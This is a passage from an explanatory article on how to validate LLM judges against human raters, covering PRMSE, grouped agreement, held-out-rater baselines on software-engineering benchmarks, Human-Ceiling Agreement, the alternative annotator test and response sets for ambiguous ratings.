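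A judge can get such a result just by avoiding extremes. If it always outputs the pool's average in the example above, its squared distance from each person's rating averages 1, while the squared distance between two people's ratings averages 2. Predicting the average is useful and often what the designer wants, but it doesn't show that the judge assesses items better than people do.

### Correcting for rater noise

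Rater noise also makes it hard to compare metrics that researchers tested on different datasets. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend a correction from educational testing, the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

PRMSE = 1 − (metric's mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

An item's true score is the average that an unlimited number of raters would give it. Nobody can observe this average, but two ratings for some of the items are enough to estimate both parts of the formula. If two raters' scores for the same item have an average squared difference of 0.8, each rating has an error variance of 0.4, half of that. Subtracting 0.4 from the variance of single ratings gives the variance of true scores, and subtracting it from the metric's squared error against single ratings gives its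 squared error against true scores.

The table applies this to one metric and two groups of raters. The uncorrected R² is 1 minus the ratio of the metric's squared error to the variance, both computed from the raters' actual scores.

| | Consistent raters | Noisy raters |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of single ratings | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Rater error variance | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Metric's squared error against single ratings | 0.56 | 1.36 |
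| Uncorrected R² | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| PRMSE | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Loukina and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 10,000 test responses and raters of varying consistency. For one scoring system, R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on which pair of raters supplied the scores, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, and the correct value was 0.80. Another common remedy, subtracting the human-machine correlation from the human-human correlation, ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones.

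To estimate PRMSE, Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 randomly chosen items with two ratings each, or about 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. With too few items, the estimate can even exceed 1. The method also assumes that rater errors average zero and don't depend on the item. This assumption fails if, for example, every available rater undervalues the same kind of answer.

Because the true score is an average, PRMSE can't show whether a metric recognises divisive items.

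### Grouping items by human agreement

A single score for a whole dataset can hide a judge's mistakes on easy items. Elangovan and colleagues therefore group items by the share of raters who agree. The table adds figures for a judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, to the earlier ones for human raters on part of MNLI. Agreement is again measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Items | Share of items | Humans with one another | Judge with human majority |
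|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five raters agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge's high overall scores, which suggest that it is as good as a person, depend on the items on which people disagreed. Even when all five people gave the same answer, the judge sometimes gave a different one. These errors are more worrying because they are hard to defend as differences of opinion.

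The judge's apparent lead on contested items is much less meaningful. Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question differently. Their agreement is 0%, but any third answer, even from a coin toss, must match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed with simulated data that a random labeller can appear to outperform humans when many items are contested.

For ratings of quality, they also propose a test that preserves the spread of opinion. They group items by median human rating, then combine all the human ratings in each group into one distribution and all the judge's ratings into another. They calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions and average it over the groups, weighted by group size. This test needs only a few ratings per item and helps show what is wrong with a judge. For example, when Mistral Large rated the coherence of summaries, it almost never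 gave a 5, although 5 was the median human rating for about a quarter of them.

Combining items can hide errors, however. Suppose three people rate one summary 1, 3 and 5, and another 3, 3 and 3. If a judge swaps these two sets of ratings in its predictions, its divergence is still zero, because both summaries have a median of 3 and so are grouped together. The test shows whether the judge predicts the right amount of disagreement within each group, but not whether it assigns that disagreement to the right items.

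### Comments on code: a fairer comparison

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) combined grouping with the held-out-rater baseline. It reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks and the best-performing LLM judge from each original study.

| Benchmark | Items | Raters per item | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of what code does | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
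| Messages explaining a change to code | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of short pieces of Java code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

Raters judged the summaries on content, conciseness and fluency, separately for two programming languages, and the messages on how well they captured what had changed and why. With readability, this makes nine comparisons. The judge scored below the held-out-rater baseline in all nine, though the difference was only 0.03 for explaining why and was not significant for readability. On readability, the judge's agreement with the pooled label was 0.28, compared with 0.40 for a held-out rater. The usual comparison would have put the judge ahead, because the raters' agreement with one another was 0.23.

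The judges seemed to beat people on some contested items. This table compares the judge's agreement with the pooled label against the two human standards.

| Contested items | Judge | Humans with one another | Held-out rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the code changed | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Content of Java summaries | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Content of Python summaries | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

For the messages, most of GPT-4's lead came from the smoothed target. When the baseline was a held-out rater, its lead fell from 0.24 to 0.06, and the remaining lead was not significant. For the summaries, using the held-out-rater baseline made no real difference. There were only three raters, so the held-out rater was compared with the median of the other two ratings, which isn't much smoother than a single rating.

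The remaining problem is that the same ratings determine both which items count as contested and how well the humans score. Raters who happened to disagree on an item are bound to get a low agreement score for it. The judge's ratings weren't used to choose the items, so the choice doesn't lower its score in the same way.

He and colleagues controlled for this selection effect in two ways. For the messages, which had six raters, they used three people's ratings to identify contested items and the other three people's ratings to evaluate both the GPT-4 judge and the held-out rater. The judge's lead averaged 0.03, or practically nothing, across all 20 ways of choosing the first three raters. GPT-4 kept a small, significant lead of 0.07 over individual raters, but that comparison did not use separate groups. The original study had also averaged three GPT-4 runs per message, which would give the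 judge some of the advantage of a smoothed rating.

The summaries had only three raters, too few to divide into groups, so the researchers held out one rater to act as the judge. They selected the items on which the other two disagreed and measured the held-out rater's lead over those two in the same way as they had measured GPT-4-turbo's.

| Lead on contested summaries | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
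| GPT-4-turbo, original comparison | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Held-out human as the judge | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, on the same items as the human | 0.26 | 0.30 |

An ordinary rater appears far better than other ordinary raters only because of how the researchers chose the items. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was smaller than the human's. This comparison is strong evidence that GPT-4-turbo's original lead doesn't show superhuman judgement, but it doesn't prove that the model is worse than people on every contested item.

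### Newer judges and the readability exception

He and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They also tried two methods that use several LLM agents: CodeVisionary, in which the agents negotiate a score, and SE-Jury, which combines several judging strategies. Both methods used GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, to save money. The table shows agreement with the pooled label over all items for five of the nine comparisons.

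| Judge | Content, Java | Content, Python | What changed | Why it changed | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge from original study | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| SE-Jury | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
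| Held-out rater | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

No newer judge beat the original one in more than four of the nine comparisons. The three general models were well below the held-out rater on every criterion in the table. But the researchers gave them the exact prompts from the original studies, so the result partly reflects instructions chosen for older models. Some of the low scores may also come from the models being stricter or more lenient than people. On the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-5.5's agreement was −0.01, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-5.5 was simply stricter than people, a correction learned from some human ratings could recover much of the lost agreement.

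Readability is the exception. Both multi-agent methods scored above the held-out rater, though the differences were not significant in the main test. CodeVisionary's lead became significant when He and colleagues scored the judge and the held-out rater against the same target, the median of the other eight people.

The discussion between agents may not explain CodeVisionary's result, since GPT-5.4-mini scored close to the human reference on readability without it, though on a different measure. The nine student raters also disagreed a lot, and a method that averages several opinions should do well compared with noisy individual raters. The result is good evidence that CodeVisionary can predict this panel's typical rating, but weaker evidence that it recognises readable code better than a person would.

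### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Grouped results are informative but awkward for ranking many judges. He and colleagues therefore propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which compares the judge with individual ratings and gives most weight to items on which people agree. It uses three average distances for each item:

- C, between pairs of human ratings
- D, between the judge's rating and the human ratings
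- R, between the human ratings and those of a random scorer, which ignores the item and picks each rating as often as people do across the benchmark

Each item has a weight w equal to R − C, or zero if that is negative. The formula is

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

A judge gets 0 if it is no closer to people's ratings than the random scorer is, and 1 if it is as close as people's ratings are to one another. The paper's worked example uses three items rated from 1 to 5 and a random scorer that picks each rating equally often.

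| Human ratings | C | R | Weight | Judge's rating | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | – |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. If the judge had given the first item a 5, its HCA would have been 1.05. A judge that outputs the median can exceed the human reference because it is closer to three people than they are to one another. A score above 1 doesn't mean the judge is more accurate than people.

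On the messages about why code had changed, contested items made up 50% of the benchmark but only 17% of the HCA weight. QwQ-32B, an older open model, scored highest on these messages, at 0.91, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on those describing what had changed, at 0.79. The readability scores ranged from 0.61 to 1.13, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. People agreed so little about readability that the random scorer was almost as close to them as they were to one another, and HCA is of little use for ranking judges when this happens.

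HCA is a reasonable summary for a metric that should reproduce clear human judgements, but a poor one for a distributional metric because it gives zero weight to the items where predicting disagreement would be most valuable. These made up between 4% and 34% of items, depending on the benchmark and criterion.

### The alternative annotator test

A research team may need a yes-or-no decision about whether an LLM can replace its human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, base this decision on whether the LLM represents the other raters about as well as each individual person does. The test has five steps:

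1. At least three people and the LLM rate the same items. Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and, for each item, measures how well that person's rating and the LLM's rating match those of the remaining people. The measure can be accuracy for labels or squared error for numbers.
3. The researcher counts how often the LLM does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
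4. A significance test checks whether the LLM's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the time and money that the LLM saves.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the LLM is closer on 20 of 100 items, the person is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the LLM's share is 75% and the person's is 80%. With an allowance of 0.2, the LLM wins (p = 0.014), although it did slightly worse than the person. With an allowance of 0.1, the same results are not significant (p = 0.23).

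Whether an LLM passes depends heavily on the allowance. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, almost every LLM passed on almost every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and almost none passed with one below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more to hire. This is sensible as a budget decision, but it makes the test most lenient when an LLM replaces the most qualified people.

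On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six LLMs tested passed with some form of prompt. Higher accuracy did not always mean a pass. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time when it sorted word associations into 16 types, but it passed because people agreed with one another only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed. The allowance was larger for MT-Bench, so leniency doesn't explain the difference, although the small number of items there made it harder to pass.

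Passing can also be uninformative when nearly all items have the same rating. A small Mistral model passed on the factual consistency of summaries, where people gave a 5 in 89% of cases and the model also gave mostly 5s. Its overall correlation with the human ratings was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare ratings in such cases. They also warn that a researcher could make an LLM look good by recruiting poor raters, so anyone who reports a pass should also report how well the human raters agreed with each other.

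### The ideal judge hides disagreement

Calderon and colleagues proved that the best possible judge on their test always predicts the raters' majority label if the researcher uses accuracy, or the mean of their ratings if the researcher uses squared error. In both cases, this judge does at least as well as every held-out person on every item.

An example with squared error shows why. Suppose three people give ratings of 1, 4 and 4, and the judge outputs the mean, 3. When the person who gave a 1 is held out, the other ratings average 4, so the judge is 1 point away from that average and the person is 3 points away. When one of the people who gave a 4 is held out, the other ratings average 2.5, so the judge is 0.5 points away and the person is 1.5 points away. The mean of all the ratings always lies between the held-out rating and the mean of the others, so the judge can't be further from the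 mean of the others than the held-out person is.

This is a problem for a distributional metric, because the test accepts only one rating per item and so can give a higher score to a judge that hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of a large pool of raters would call each comment in a set toxic, and three random members of the pool rate the comments. A judge that always answers "toxic" does at least as well as a held-out person 94% of the time. A judge that answers "toxic" for a random 60% of the comments, matching the pool's split, does so only 88% of the time.

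A designer can avoid penalising a distributional metric by first reducing its predicted distribution to the most probable label or the mean, whichever matches the researcher's measure. This tests only part of the prediction, so the full distribution needs a separate test that applies a proper scoring rule to individual ratings.

The held-out-rater idea can also provide a human standard for that test, if the split among the other raters serves as a forecast of the held-out rater's answer. This standard is too easy to beat when there are few raters. With the 60–40 split, a perfect forecast has an average Brier score of 0.24, while a forecast from four other raters averages 0.30 because of sampling error. A metric that scores 0.28 beats the panel without having learned the correct split.

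Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. For subjective tasks, they call for methods that test whether a judge can represent a range of opinions, and they propose a version of their test that puts more emphasis on minority views.

### When a rater would accept two answers

All the tests so far assume that a person's single answer is a good record of what they think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Someone who reads a borderline comment may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, but most rating tasks require a single choice. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. They use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one answer is reasonable.

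Testing judges on forced choices can make the wrong one look best. Suppose every person would accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" for each of 100 borderline comments, but chooses "not toxic" when forced to pick one. Judge A also accepts both answers but picks "toxic" when forced, while Judge B accepts only "not toxic". Judge B matches people's forced choices on all 100 comments and Judge A on none. The results reverse when the judges are compared with people on response sets, which include every answer a rater would accept. A platform that wants to remove comments that people could reasonably consider toxic should use Judge A.

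The difference can matter even when only some raters are undecided. If 30% of people choose "toxic" for a comment and 30% of the others would also accept that label, then 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 51% find it reasonable. A platform that removes comments when at least half of its raters find "toxic" reasonable would remove this one, but would keep it if it counted only the forced choices.

Guerdan and colleagues collected both forced choices and response sets from LLMs, and found that the models resolved indeterminate items very differently. When a model answered no to whether a summary was fluent, the estimated chance that it would also accept yes ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. The researchers then selected judges using various measures of agreement and tested how well the selected judges filtered content or estimated how common a property was.

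When LLMs rated the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one comparison of forced-choice distributions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), reports that across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

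These losses partly depend on an assumption about how often people who chose one answer would also accept the other. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate human response sets, varying that rate. The fluency example assumes that people would accept only the answer they chose. The experiments show that the wrong test can cause large losses, but measuring the usual loss would require response sets from human raters.

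The simplest remedy is to remove the ambiguity from the task, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it when both answers seem reasonable. Otherwise, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set", and using squared error to compare the share of people who accept each answer with the judge's share. A team that already has forced choices can collect both kinds of answer for a small sample and use it to estimate the remaining response sets. In the simulations, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete response sets. When only forced choices were available, the best measure was often the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the judge's distribution from the human one.

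### Matching the test to the target

The held-out-rater baseline is the right human comparison for a metric that predicts a pooled label. The comparison needs separate results for clear and contested items and a control for selection effects. PRMSE is useful when the label is a mean and the researcher wants to compare results from datasets with different amounts of rater noise. A team can use the alternative annotator test to decide whether to stop hiring raters, provided it can justify the test's allowance.

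Testing a distributional metric requires items with many raters each and a proper scoring rule that compares the metric's forecasts with the individual ratings. If each item has only three or four ratings, Elangovan and colleagues' grouped divergence can still show whether the metric predicts too little or too much disagreement overall. Collecting response sets is worth the extra effort when a decision depends on how many people would find a label acceptable.

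A model of an individual rater should be tested against that person's own ratings, on items it hasn't seen them rate, with error measured separately for each rater. A model that perfectly matched other people's pooled ratings would have learned nothing about the person. The test should also include a metric that predicts the same rating from everyone for a given item, to show how much the personal information adds. As with a single expert, asking people to rate some items again shows roughly how much agreement to expect.

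When the reference is a single expert, Calderon and colleagues adapt their test by treating that expert's ratings as correct and recruiting less qualified people for comparison. The LLM passes if it matches the expert about as well as those people do. This shows whether the LLM is a better substitute for the expert than the people a team could realistically hire, but the result means little if those people are careless or don't understand the task.
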